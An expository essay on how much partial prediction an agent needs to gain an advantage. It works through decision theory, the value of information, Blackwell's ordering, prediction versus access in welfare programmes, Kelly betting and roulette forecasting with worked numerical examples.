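# How much prediction an agent needs to gain an advantage

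## What does it mean to predict a system only in part?

To predict a system is to form a belief, ahead of time, about what it will do. Astronomers predict comets, meteorologists predict the weather and poker players predict one another, but hardly any of them know everything about what they predict. A poker player who knows that an opponent bluffs too often, but can't tell whether this hand is a bluff, has predicted the opponent in part and can make money from it. Researchers in decision theory, game theory, the physics of chaotic systems and, more recently, artificial intelligence study how good a partial prediction must be to give an advantage, and how large that advantage is.

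Writers in these fields call whoever does the choosing an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program. An agent gains an advantage from a forecast when it can expect to do better with the forecast than without it. (People also speak of an advantage over a rival, which is a different comparison: two farmers who read the same good weather forecast both bring in more hay, and neither gets ahead of the other.)

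### Laplace's intellect

The best-known description of complete prediction comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that can use all of this in its calculations. To this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

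The demon's prediction is complete in three senses: it covers every variable, down to the lightest atom; it reaches every future moment, however remote; and it is certain rather than probabilistic. A real forecast can be nearly complete in one of these senses and far from it in another. A casino can forecast its yearly takings closely but cannot predict the next spin of the wheel. A weather service forecasts a great many variables, but only for a few days. In an example Laplace gives, the astronomer Edmond Halley forecast a single event, the return of a comet, decades ahead, and dated it to the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759.

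*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) lists what an agent would need to predict as Laplace's demon does: unlimited computing power, the true laws of the system and an exact observation of its present state. An apprentice who has the first two but only blurred observations cannot say for certain what will happen, but she can still work out probabilities that are good enough for placing bets or setting insurance premiums. An agent can therefore act well without certainty. Lacking the true laws may be a bigger problem. A second apprentice, whose equation for the fish in a pond was off by at most half a per cent of the pond's capacity at each weekly step, got sensible probabilities for four weeks and almost wholly wrong ones by the eighth.

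Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the demon. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (Lawrence, 2026) calls the demon a straw man, because within two pages Laplace moves on to his main point, that people are ignorant of most causes and need probability to deal with their ignorance. This reading seems right, since the rest of the essay is about dice, juries and life tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives a stronger reason to set the demon aside. According to that entry, mathematical work of the last two centuries has shown that no intelligence inside a world like ours, not even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict that world's whole future.

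### What a decision needs

Decisions rarely require complete prediction, so being unable to achieve it matters less than it might seem. Suppose that a bus comes at some minute between 8:00 and 8:10, and that a commuter has no idea which. She can catch it by being at the stop by 8:00, without knowing the exact minute, who is driving, how full the bus is or where it will be at noon.

Whether she ought to be there by 8:00 depends on how bad it is for her to wait or to miss the bus. Decision theorists compare such options by their expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. Suppose the bus is equally likely to come at any moment in the ten minutes, each minute of waiting lowers her payoff by one unit, and missing the bus lowers it by thirty. Arriving at 8:00 then lowers her payoff by five units on average. Arriving at 8:05 lowers it by more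 than sixteen, since she misses the bus half the time. But if another bus followed close behind, so that missing the first lowered her payoff by only four units, she would do best to arrive at 8:06, even though she knows no more about when the first bus will come.

The example also shows a limit on how much better knowledge could help her. If missing the bus means losing thirty units, a perfect forecast would save her only the five minutes of waiting. Decision theorists call this saving the value of information, which is the rise in expected payoff from deciding with a forecast instead of without it. She also doesn't need certainty. Suppose the bus comes at 7:58 on one day in a hundred. To be safe, she would have to wait two extra minutes on the other ninety-nine days, losing 198 units to save thirty, so she should accept the occasional miss.

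New knowledge changes a decision by changing probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is known. Laplace illustrates this with three urns, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. The chance of drawing a black ball from the third urn is one in three. Someone who learns that the first urn holds white balls should raise it to one in two, and someone who learns that the second does too can be certain of drawing black, even though the contents of the urns haven't changed.

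The same shift can matter a good deal on a motorway. In *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, Xu (2026) asks which other road users an automated car needs to predict, and works through a case in which the car could change lanes but a truck in the next lane hides another vehicle on its far side. The hidden vehicle cuts in 15% of the time overall, which is its base rate, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes. Xu scores a safe lane change in front of a braking truck as 1, a dangerous one as -1, and staying in lane as 0. A driver who sees the truck brake but still uses the base rate expects to gain 0.7 and changes lanes. A driver who connects the braking to the hidden vehicle correctly expects to lose 0.2 by changing lanes, and so stays in lane.

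The better-informed driver expects the hidden vehicle to cut in whenever the truck brakes. This forecast is wrong four times in ten when the truck brakes, but it still reverses the decision, because the driver only needs to know whether the probability is above or below one half. An observation can also harm an agent that makes no prediction from it. In Xu's model, a driver who sees the truck but draws no inference does worse than one who never looked, for whom staying in lane is the best policy.

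When an agent is predicting another player, the comparison with "no forecast" needs more care, because a player can often secure something without any forecast. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the game's value against any opponent. The value is the average result when both sides play as well as they can. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with each move equally likely. It breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy, as long as they cannot foresee the random choice itself. A forecast of the opponent is therefore useful only if it helps the player get more than the guaranteed value.

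### Why accuracy alone misleads

The accuracy of a partial forecast, meaning the share of cases in which it is right, means little without knowing which cases were counted and how often the outcome occurs anyway. If it rains on 10% of days, a forecaster who says "dry" every morning is right 90% of the time, but the forecast is useless because it never changes.

Over a hundred days, ten of them wet, a second forecaster in the same place predicts rain on twenty and is right about nine. She has raised eleven false alarms and missed one wet day, so her accuracy is 88%, lower than her colleague's. A farmer with hay to dry would still much rather listen to her. Her mistakes are mostly false alarms, which do the farmer little harm, and her forecasts separate days when rain is likely enough to worry about from days when it hardly ever comes.

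Many forecasters give probabilities, which are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. If it rains on 45% of the days for which a forecaster says 45%, and her other forecasts are equally accurate, her numbers can be used directly to calculate expected payoffs. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. Where it rains on 10% of days, someone who announces "10% chance of rain" every day of the year is perfectly calibrated. The second forecaster would also be calibrated if she said 45% on her twenty days and a little over 1% on the other eighty, and her forecasts would be useful because those two numbers are far apart. Calibration also shows less than people tend to assume because a forecaster can achieve it even against an adversary who picks the outcomes, a 1998 result that Young (2026) recalls in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*.

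Any of these grades also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast reaches. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, give the weather as their example. Large simulations of the atmosphere do well for a few days, but according to the essay, after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the historical climate of the place. Beyond that horizon, a forecaster can fall back on this base rate, which is often good enough for decisions such as what to pack for Norway in January.

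### What more knowledge could remove

Our commuter's uncertainty about the bus would vanish if she had an app that tracked it. Other uncertainty might remain no matter how much anyone knew. Engineers and statisticians call the first kind epistemic and the second aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice.

Dice are a poor symbol of true randomness, because dice and coins are probably predictable in principle. The mathematician Peter Bierhorst of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology points out that someone who could see the exact path of a tumbling coin could predict how it lands. Laplace thought that everything was like this. He wrote that the path of a molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them is our ignorance.

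Quantum physics is the main reason to think he was wrong. In 2025, NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder opened a public service that generates random numbers from pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose properties match more closely than classical physics allows, even at a distance. Each measurement is random, and this unusually close match is the evidence that the numbers are truly random. NIST physicist Krister Shalm describes true randomness as "something that nothing in the universe can predict in advance".

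That strong claim rests on theory as well as on the experiment. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argued that no future theory could tell an observer more about a measurement than quantum theory already does, provided that experimenters can choose their measurements freely. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, finds an unwarranted assumption in their proof. On Lin's account, the result is guaranteed only when quantum theory makes the outcome certain or leaves it completely uncertain, and a better theory might still improve predictions in the cases between. So there is a good case that no observer can eliminate all uncertainty, though physicists still argue about how much must remain.

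For most decisions the line falls elsewhere, and its position depends partly on the person who builds the model. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an engineering paper on risk and reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that what one model treats as irreducible noise may turn out to be structure in a richer model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary a decision about where to stop refining, and adds a third category, doubt about whether the model has the right variables. The apprentice with the slightly wrong equation for his fish had this third kind of trouble, which mattered more than his blurred measurements.

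Young shows that even "more data would remove it" is too loose a test for removable uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin has been flipped once and the result hidden. In place A, outcomes are random and unrelated to the coin, while in place B every outcome matches the hidden result. A forecaster who must predict B but can collect records only from A will still be at fifty-fifty after a million records, although a single observation in B would settle the matter. The uncertainty is removable, but not by this forecaster. If an agent has to choose immediately, the source of the uncertainty makes no difference, because a probability of one half enters the expected payoff in the same way. The source does matter when the agent is deciding whether to gather more data and where to look.

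### Two disputes

Heninger and Johnson observe that if the world were as predictable as it is to Laplace's demon, one would expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to exploit that regularity and excel at anything. They argue that the world is not that predictable because of chaos, the rapid growth of small errors about a system's starting state. They conclude that some abilities have low ceilings even for a mind with unlimited computing power, and that intelligence becomes much less useful where it cannot improve the forecast. They allow that the statistics of a chaotic system may stay predictable when its particular course does not, so whether a limit on forecasting also limits achievement is a further question. The commuter could not forecast her bus but caught it by waiting at the stop, and it is not obvious how many of the goals that people or machines care about can be reached in a similar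 way, without a forecast.

The other dispute starts from the opposite extreme, a predictor that is almost never wrong, and here the agent is the one being predicted. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory, such a predictor has already set the agent's rewards based on its forecast of the agent's choice. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should choose as though the decision bore on what the predictor has already done, and about whether any of that disagreement depends on the predictor being nearly perfect.

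## When is an unreliable forecast worth anything?

Suppose a fruit grower can cover her trees for the night at a cost of 30, and a frost does 100 of damage to uncovered trees and none to covered ones. Frost comes on 20% of nights. If she knows nothing more, leaving the trees uncovered costs her 20 a night on average, less than the 30 for covering them, so she leaves them uncovered. She would cover them only if she thought the probability of frost was above 30%.

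With a perfect forecaster, she would cover the trees only on frosty nights, at an average cost of 6 a night, and save 14 a night. Suppose instead that her forecaster is right on 80% of frosty nights and 80% of frost-free nights. Over a hundred nights, he warns her before 16 of the 20 frosts and raises 16 false alarms. Half of his warnings are right, which is well above 30%, so she covers the trees on all 32 nights and pays 960. The four frosts he misses cost her another 400. Her average cost is therefore 13.6 a night, a saving of 6.4, which is a bit less than half of what perfect prediction would save.

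A forecaster who is right 60% of the time is no use to her. His warning raises the probability of frost from 20% to 27%, and his all-clear lowers it to 14%. Both are below her 30% threshold for covering the trees, so she leaves them uncovered whatever he says. If she followed his forecasts, she would lose 1.2 more a night than if she ignored them.

The break-even point lies between the two, at an accuracy of about 63%. If the forecaster's accuracy is q, the probability of frost after a warning is 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)), which exceeds 0.3 when q is above 24/38. Each further percentage point of accuracy saves her 0.38 a night.

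### The value of information

To define the value of information, write v(p) for the best expected payoff open to an agent who gives the event probability p. For the grower, v(p) is −100p or −30, whichever is larger. The probability she starts with is her prior, and the one she holds after hearing the forecast is her posterior. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, define the value of information as

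E[v(posterior)] − v(prior),

where E stands for the average over all the forecasts she might hear. The posteriors have to average out to the prior. The 60% forecaster's 27% and 14%, weighted by how often he gives each answer, come to 20%.

An agent who interprets forecasts correctly can't lose by hearing one, since she is free to ignore it. To gain, she needs some forecast to change what she does. De Lara and Gossner prove that information is worth nothing exactly when some action that was best beforehand is certain to remain best afterwards. If such an action exists, she can do no better than take it whatever she hears, so her payoff is the same as without the forecast. Otherwise, any action she might have chosen beforehand is worse than another after some forecast, and she gains by switching when she hears that forecast.

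The accuracy the forecaster needs therefore depends on the cost of covering the trees, because that cost determines the probability at which the grower changes her mind.

| Cost of covering | What she does without a forecast | Accuracy needed | Saved at 60% | Saved at 80% | Saved at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Covers every night | above 69% | 0 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 20 | Indifferent | above 50% | 3.2 | 9.6 | 16 |
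| 30 | Never covers | above 63% | 0 | 6.4 | 14 |
| 60 | Never covers | above 86% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

When covering costs 10, the forecast helps by identifying the nights when she doesn't need to cover. When it costs 20, covering and not covering are equally good without a forecast, so any accuracy above 50% helps. The 60% forecaster who was useless to her at a cost of 30 now saves her 3.2 a night.

Two forecasts can also be valuable together when neither is worth anything alone. Suppose covering costs 30 again, and the grower has two 60% forecasters who make their mistakes independently. Both warn of frost on one night in five, and the probability of frost on those nights is 36%. If she covers the trees only then, she saves an average of 1.2 a night over all nights. Some agents can also benefit from a weak forecast by updating it over time or betting on it repeatedly, but the grower makes one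 decision a night and can't reinvest what she saves.

### When is one forecaster better than another?

Any grower who had to choose would take the 80% forecaster over the 60% one, whatever her covers cost. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell, to whom Xu traces the formal study of the value of information, worked out when such a preference is universal. In his ordering, one source of information ranks above another if every agent can expect to do at least as well with it in every decision problem.

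There are too many decision problems to check each one, but Blackwell proved that a much simpler test gives the same answer. The better source passes if someone could turn it into the worse one by adding random noise, which economists call garbling. The noise must be the same in every state of the world because whoever adds it doesn't know the true state, as *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) points out. The 80% forecaster passes this test. If he rolled a die each night and reversed his forecast whenever it came up one or two, he would be right 60% of the time. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) gives the test in matrix form. Let E hold the probability of each signal in each state, with one column per state. A source E′ is a garbling of E if E′ = GE for some matrix G with no negative entries and columns that each sum to one.

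Many pairs of sources fail the test in both directions. Suppose Anna warns the grower before every frost but also raises a false alarm on 40% of frost-free nights, while Ben never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of frosts. Anna is right on 68% of nights and Ben on 92%. When covering costs 30, Ben saves the grower 8.4 a night and Anna only 4.4. When covering costs 10, Anna saves her 4.8 and Ben only 0.8. A grower with cheap covers mainly wants to know when it is safe to leave them off, and Ben's silence is only weak evidence of that. Neither forecaster is better for every grower, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them.

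*Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the ordering "quite demanding" for this reason and proposes a looser one. Lehmann's older alternative (1988) compares sources only in problems where states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions are better suited to higher states. It ranks more pairs of sources, but it wouldn't rank Anna and Ben, because the grower's problem is already of this kind and her preference still flips. A single decision usually doesn't need a general ranking, since one can calculate what each source is worth to the agent.

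### The first small amount of information

With covers at 30, the grower gains nothing from raising accuracy from 50% to 63%, and each point after that adds the same amount. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that something similar happens much more generally. Under certain conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero, so the value per unit approaches zero as the amount of information does. If the information is worth anything, its marginal value must then increase over some range.

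According to *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), the nonconcavity means that agents won't buy small quantities of information and will tend to specialise in producing it, and that a small change in its price can make demand jump.

The original theorem assumes a finite number of states and signals. It measures the amount of information by a number that is zero when the signals reveal nothing, and it adds two conditions:

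- The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly (in mathematical terms, is differentiable) as the amount of information rises from zero.
- The agent has a best plan that changes continuously too. With no information it prescribes the same action after every signal, and with very little information it prescribes nearly the same action.

Chade and Schlee explain why these conditions lead to the result. A little information makes some signals more likely in some states, and it lets the agent adjust her action. At the start she takes the same action after every signal, so a change in how likely each signal is is worth nothing to her. Adjusting her action is worth almost nothing because it was already the best one for her old belief, and small departures from a best action barely change the payoff.

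Suppose a grower can cover any fraction of her orchard, rather than all or none of it, and that covering a fraction x costs 50x² because the last trees are the hardest to reach. Her best choice is to cover a fraction equal to the probability of frost, which is a fifth without a forecast. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time saves her about 0.05 a night, and one who is right 60% of the time saves her about 0.21. Doubling the forecaster's edge over a coin toss roughly quadruples the saving, so a slight edge is worth very little.

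De Lara and Gossner find the same patterns in a model in which an insurance customer learns that her risk is slightly higher or lower than she thought. With their numbers, she buys no insurance if the probability of loss is below about 33%. Well below that threshold, small news is worth nothing to her. Above it, she adjusts her cover a little, and the value of the news grows with the square of its size. If she is exactly at the threshold, and so undecided, the value grows in direct proportion to the size of the news.

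This undecided customer and the grower whose covers cost 20 are exceptions to the theorem. Their best plans don't change continuously, because each is indifferent between two quite different actions and will switch from one to the other on the slightest evidence. Chade and Schlee give an example of this kind, and others in which the signals cause the exception.

In one of their examples, the signal is rare but conclusive. In the orchard, this would be an instrument that never raises a false alarm but detects only 1% of frosts. With covers at 30, it saves the grower 0.14 a night, since on one frosty night in a hundred she pays 30 instead of losing 100. An instrument that detects 2% saves her twice as much, so returns don't increase. The signal doesn't have to be conclusive. De Lara and Gossner consider an agent who watches for an occasional event, such as a drop in the wind, that is more common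 in one state than the other. Even a brief watch has value in proportion to its length if a single sighting would change her action.

Chade and Schlee's other important exception is sampling. Economists often measure information by the number of independent observations, each equal to the truth plus a normally distributed error, and treat that number as continuous. The first observations then separate the states so quickly that the smoothness condition fails, and several well-known models of this type show diminishing returns from the start. But in another of their sampling examples, each further observation is worth more than the last, no matter how many came before. They conclude that the Radner-Stiglitz result requires strong conditions, but that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

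*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that doesn't depend on the agent's payoffs. If the average distance between posterior and prior shrinks faster than the amount of information does, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for everyone. Otherwise, under general assumptions, it is worth having for at least one agent. The frost forecasts fall in the second case. The average shift in the grower's belief is about 3 percentage points at 55% accuracy and about 6 at 60%, so it shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's edge, and a grower whose covers cost 20 benefits from even a slight edge.

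These results depend on what counts as a small amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount by how far a signal moves the agent's beliefs from her prior on average. One such measure is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Many different signals contain the same amount of information, and Whitmeyer gives the agent whichever is best for her decision. The first small amount then always has positive marginal value, and each further amount adds no more value than the one before. If she instead gets the least useful signal containing each amount, the first small amount is worthless for almost every prior.

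In the orchard example, the 60% forecaster gives the grower about 0.019 bits of information by the entropy measure, about the same as an instrument that detects 4% of frosts with no false alarms. But when covers cost 30, the forecaster saves her nothing, while the instrument saves her 0.56 a night.

Chade and Schlee considered the objection that increasing returns are an artefact of the units, and they proved that relabelling the amounts can't remove the problem once information has a cost that rises from the first unit. This doesn't conflict with Whitmeyer's result, because relabelling keeps the same signals in the same order, whereas Whitmeyer changes which signals are on offer. So the Radner-Stiglitz result is a good guide only for an agent who must take a weak forecast in whatever form it comes. An agent who can choose what to ask for should ask for a rare, strong warning rather than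 a constant stream of faint ones.

### Better prediction or wider access?

Governments face a version of the grower's problem when they use predictions to decide whom to help. More than half of US public schools have systems that predict which students are likely to drop out, so that counsellors can concentrate on them (Perdomo, 2024). A school with money to spare could improve the predictions or hire another counsellor. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* compares these options using the prediction-access ratio, the gain from slightly wider access divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. If the ratio is 10, the school should hire the counsellor unless that costs more than ten times as much as improving the predictions.

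Perdomo's results are theoretical. In his main model, the benefit people get from being helped follows a bell curve, and the planner helps those with the highest predicted benefit. The total benefit equals that of choosing people at random plus a term proportional to the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. When a programme reaches less than 5% of people, the prediction-access ratio is roughly this correlation divided by the share of people reached. If a predictor explains 1% of the variance in benefits (a correlation of 0.1) and the programme reaches 1% of the population, the ratio is about 10, although the proof establishes this only to within a factor of four. The ratio is usually higher when the benefit is all or nothing, such as graduating or not.

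In this model, even a very weak prediction has value, because it is enough to break a tie. A planner who has a few places to fill and knows nothing about the applicants is indifferent about whom to pick, like the grower whose covers cost 20. This indifference is why the result is consistent with Radner and Stiglitz, though the two may seem to conflict.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask the same question about programmes that aim to find the people in greatest need. They measure success by the share of the worst-off group that the programme screens, and prediction by R², the share of the variance in outcomes that the predictor explains. They prove that a marginal improvement in R² matters most either when the predictor explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and the programme has just enough capacity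 to screen the whole worst-off group.

Suppose that the worst-off are 15% of the population and that the programme can screen 15%. Choosing at random finds 15% of the worst-off. By their formula, raising R² from 0 to 0.01 lifts this to about 19%, but raising it from 0.15 to 0.16 adds only 0.7 percentage points. Raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds about 6 points, from 94% to 100%. The gain from 0 to 0.01 is large partly because R² is the square of the correlation, so an R² of 0.01 is already a correlation of 0.1. The gain from 0.99 to 1 is large on either scale, because many people lie close to the cutoff and even tiny errors put some of them on the wrong side.

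Between these extremes, capacity usually matters more. In the same example, with R² at 0.15, screening another 1% of the population finds about 1.6% more of the worst-off, more than twice the gain from raising R² by one point. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that adding a point of capacity helps at least as much as adding a point of R² whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the group in need is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the programme can't screen more people than the group contains.

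They then tested this on German administrative records of 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. A model trained on the earlier years to predict how long each person would stay unemployed reached an R² of 0.15 on spells from 2015, which they describe as typical for such predictions. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment in Germany. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers.

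They compared the two kinds of improvement by adding ten percentage points to either screening capacity or R². They raised R² by shrinking all of the model's errors by the same proportion, which a real upgrade might not do. With their trained model, extra capacity generally helped more when capacity was no larger than the group in need. When they replaced the model with random selection, better prediction helped more, except when the office could screen fewer than about 10% of jobseekers.

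These comparisons leave out the harm of helping the wrong person. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count no loss from a false alarm, and Perdomo limits his conclusions to programmes that benefit most of the people they reach. The grower couldn't follow the same advice, because widening access would mean covering her trees on more nights, which costs 30 each time. But where false alarms do little harm, a modest predictor may be good enough. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tried a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. Its R² was 5% lower than the full model's, and it found 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need, a gap that an office could close by screening a few more people.

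## How can a small forecasting edge produce a large gain?

Unlike the fruit grower, a gambler can use a weak forecast on thousands of bets and stake her earlier winnings on the later ones. Her advantage is how much more she gains than she would by betting at the same odds without a forecast. Without a forecast, she would break even on average at fair odds.

### Repetition

Suppose a bettor makes one-dollar bets at even money, so that each bet wins or loses a dollar, and picks the right side 51% of the time. Her edge is one percentage point, because she would break even at 50%. She expects to gain 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 dollars per bet. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is almost exactly one dollar, so the typical effect of luck on a single bet is about fifty times her expected gain from skill.

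If the bets are independent, good and bad luck partly cancel. Over n bets her expected gain is 0.02n dollars, while the standard deviation is only √n. After 100 bets she expects to be up 2 dollars, give or take 10, and has a 54% chance of being ahead. After 1,000 bets the chance is 73%. After 10,000 she expects to be up 200 dollars, give or take 100, and the chance is about 98%.

The number of bets she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her edge. At 55% she would have the same 98% chance after about 400 bets, while at 50.1% she would need about a million. Repetition makes her gain reliable, but the gain is still small relative to the total she stakes. At 51%, she has to stake 10,000 dollars to expect a gain of 200.

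### Reinvestment

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while she can still bet on them. If the wire never made a mistake, she would bet all her money on every game and double it each time.

With a wire that is right 55% of the time, staking everything on every bet still gives her the highest expected wealth. After ten bets, her expected wealth is 2.6 times her starting wealth. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, so she has a 99.7% chance of being broke by then.

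Suppose instead that she always stakes the same fraction f of her wealth. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, which average out over many bets just as the one-dollar gains did. If she wins with probability p, the long-run growth rate per bet is

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives

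f = 2p − 1.

With that stake, the growth rate is

g = p ln 2p + (1 − p) ln 2(1 − p).

A bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets should stake 10% of her wealth on each, which makes it grow by about 0.5% per bet. Over 1,000 bets, her wealth typically multiplies about 150 times. If she wins only 51%, she should stake 2%, and her wealth typically grows by just 22% over 1,000 bets. The growth rate is roughly (2p − 1)²/2, where p is her chance of winning and 2p − 1 is her edge, so cutting the edge to a fifth cuts the growth rate to one twenty-fifth.

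"Typically" here means the median result, which half of such gamblers would beat. Even with the right stakes, about 6% of gamblers with a 55% chance of winning each bet would have less money after 1,000 bets than they started with, as would about 39% of those with a 51% chance.

Kelly argued that in a game that never ends, someone who uses this stake will, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and then stay ahead. He accepted that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being rich compared with being broke.

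### Growth and information

With logarithms to base two, Kelly's growth rate equals the rate at which a noisy wire transmits information, which the mathematician Claude Shannon had defined eight years earlier. Statisticians now call this rate mutual information, and it equals the expected fall in entropy from hearing the signal. A wire that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.0072 bits per game, so the gambler's money doubles roughly every 138 games.

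The result also applies when outcomes aren't equally likely. Suppose frost comes on 20% of nights and a bookmaker offers fair odds, so a winning dollar pays back 5 dollars on frost and 1.25 on no frost. The gambler hires the forecaster who is right 60% of the time, whose forecasts were no use to the fruit grower when covering the trees cost 30. Following Kelly's rule, the gambler divides all her money between the two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities given the forecast. She puts 27% on frost after a warning and 14% after an all-clear, with the rest on no frost. The forecasts provide about 0.019 bits of information a night, so her money doubles about every 54 nights.

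The forecaster is useful to her because fair odds leave her indifferent before she hears the forecast, like the grower whose covers cost 20. If the odds aren't fair but the bookmaker takes no cut, she should still divide her money the same way and ignore the posted odds. The forecaster then raises her growth rate by exactly the mutual information.

### Overestimating the edge

To choose her stake, the gambler has to know her success rate, and she will usually have to estimate it. Suppose she believes it is 55% when it is really 52%. She stakes 10% of her wealth each time instead of 4%, and her growth rate is

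0.52 ln 1.1 + 0.48 ln 0.9 = −0.001.

After 1,000 bets she typically has about 36% of her starting wealth. With a 4% stake she would have more than doubled it.

She was right that she had an edge, since each bet had a positive expected payoff. Her expected wealth after 1,000 bets is 54 times her starting wealth, because a few gamblers in her position get extremely lucky. The typical gambler loses money because a 10% gain doesn't make up for a 10% loss.

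The table gives typical wealth after 1,000 bets, as a multiple of starting wealth.

| Share of wealth staked | Success rate 51% | Success rate 52% | Success rate 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.00 | 2.2 | 25 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 2.1 | 43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.36 | 150 |
| 20% | almost nothing | almost nothing | 0.87 |

Growth disappears at about twice the right stake, and beyond that the gambler typically loses money. Staking too little is less harmful, because half the right stake still gives her about three quarters of the growth rate. A gambler who thinks she wins 55% of the time but isn't sure could therefore stake 5% of her money. She would multiply her money 43 times if she was right, and double it if her true win rate was 52%.

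### Costs, correlation and limits

The calculations so far assume that betting is free. If a winning $1 bet earns only 95 cents, the break-even success rate rises to 51.3%, so the gambler who wins 51% of the time should stop betting. At a 55% success rate, the best stake falls to 7.6% of wealth, and 1,000 bets typically multiply wealth by 16 instead of 150.

Kelly found that when a racetrack keeps a share of the money, the best plan can include a bet that loses money on average. Suppose three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a winning $1 bet returns $3 on either of the first two horses and $2.50 on the third. Under Kelly's formula, the gambler bets 30% of her money on the first horse and 10% on the second, and keeps the rest. The bet on the second horse returns an average of 90 cents per dollar, but it pays out when her main bet loses.

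The bets may also be correlated. If a common cause gave every pair of bets a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation over 10,000 one-dollar bets would rise from 100 dollars to about 1,000. The chance that the 51% gambler is ahead would fall from 98% to about 58%, and making more bets would hardly raise it. Correlation is even more dangerous for someone who stakes a share of her wealth. If she puts 10% of her money on each of ten simultaneous bets, and they all win or lose together, she has staked everything on one event.

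Reinvestment may be impossible too. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the dollar wherever its expected payoff is highest, and if he wins 55% of his bets, he will make about 100 dollars in 1,000 weeks. A cap on stakes has a similar effect. A gambler with 1,000 dollars who wins 55% of the time would start by staking 100. If the bookmaker never accepts more than that, she can expect to have about 11,000 dollars after 1,000 bets. Without the cap, she would typically have about 150,000.

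Finally, betting on an edge can destroy it. Racetracks often pool all the bets and share them among the winners, so the odds on a horse get worse as people back it. Suppose two horses have each attracted 1,000 dollars, and a few people know that one of them has a 55% chance of winning. Once they put another 222 dollars on it, the odds are fair, and betting more gives them no advantage. Kelly thought something similar probably happens in the stock market.

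### Roulette

A random bet at European roulette loses 2.7% on average, because the wheel has 37 pockets and a winning number pays only 35 to 1. But casinos traditionally accept bets briefly after the croupier launches the ball, which gives a player time to measure how it is moving. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) tested whether such measurements are enough to make a profit.

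In Small and Tse's simplest method, someone presses a button each time the roulette ball or a mark on the wheel passes a fixed point. These times show how fast the ball and wheel are moving and how quickly they are slowing. On a level table, the ball leaves the outer rim when its speed drops to a value that depends on the size and slope of the track. A simple model can calculate when the ball will leave the rim, when it will reach the metal deflectors further in, and which pocket will be under it at that moment. They treat the bouncing that follows as random.

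Small and Tse predicted the correct half of the roulette wheel in 13 of 22 spins. A winning bet on 18 numbers doubles the stake, so the return at this success rate is 2 × 13/22 − 1, or 18%. The sample is too small to show much. Small and Tse report a p-value below 0.15, but someone guessing at random would get 13 or more right about 22% of the time. At the same success rate, reaching two standard deviations above chance would take around 90 spins.

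A gambler who trusted the 59% figure would stake 18% of her money on every spin. If her true success rate were 54%, which is well within the margin of error, she would typically lose money.

They also filmed 700 spins with a camera above the wheel. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would easily explain, and unusually rarely in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel earlier. For 30 of the 37 positions relative to the predicted pocket, the results stayed within the range that chance would produce 90% of the time. So even with good measurements, the bouncing hides most of what the model can predict.

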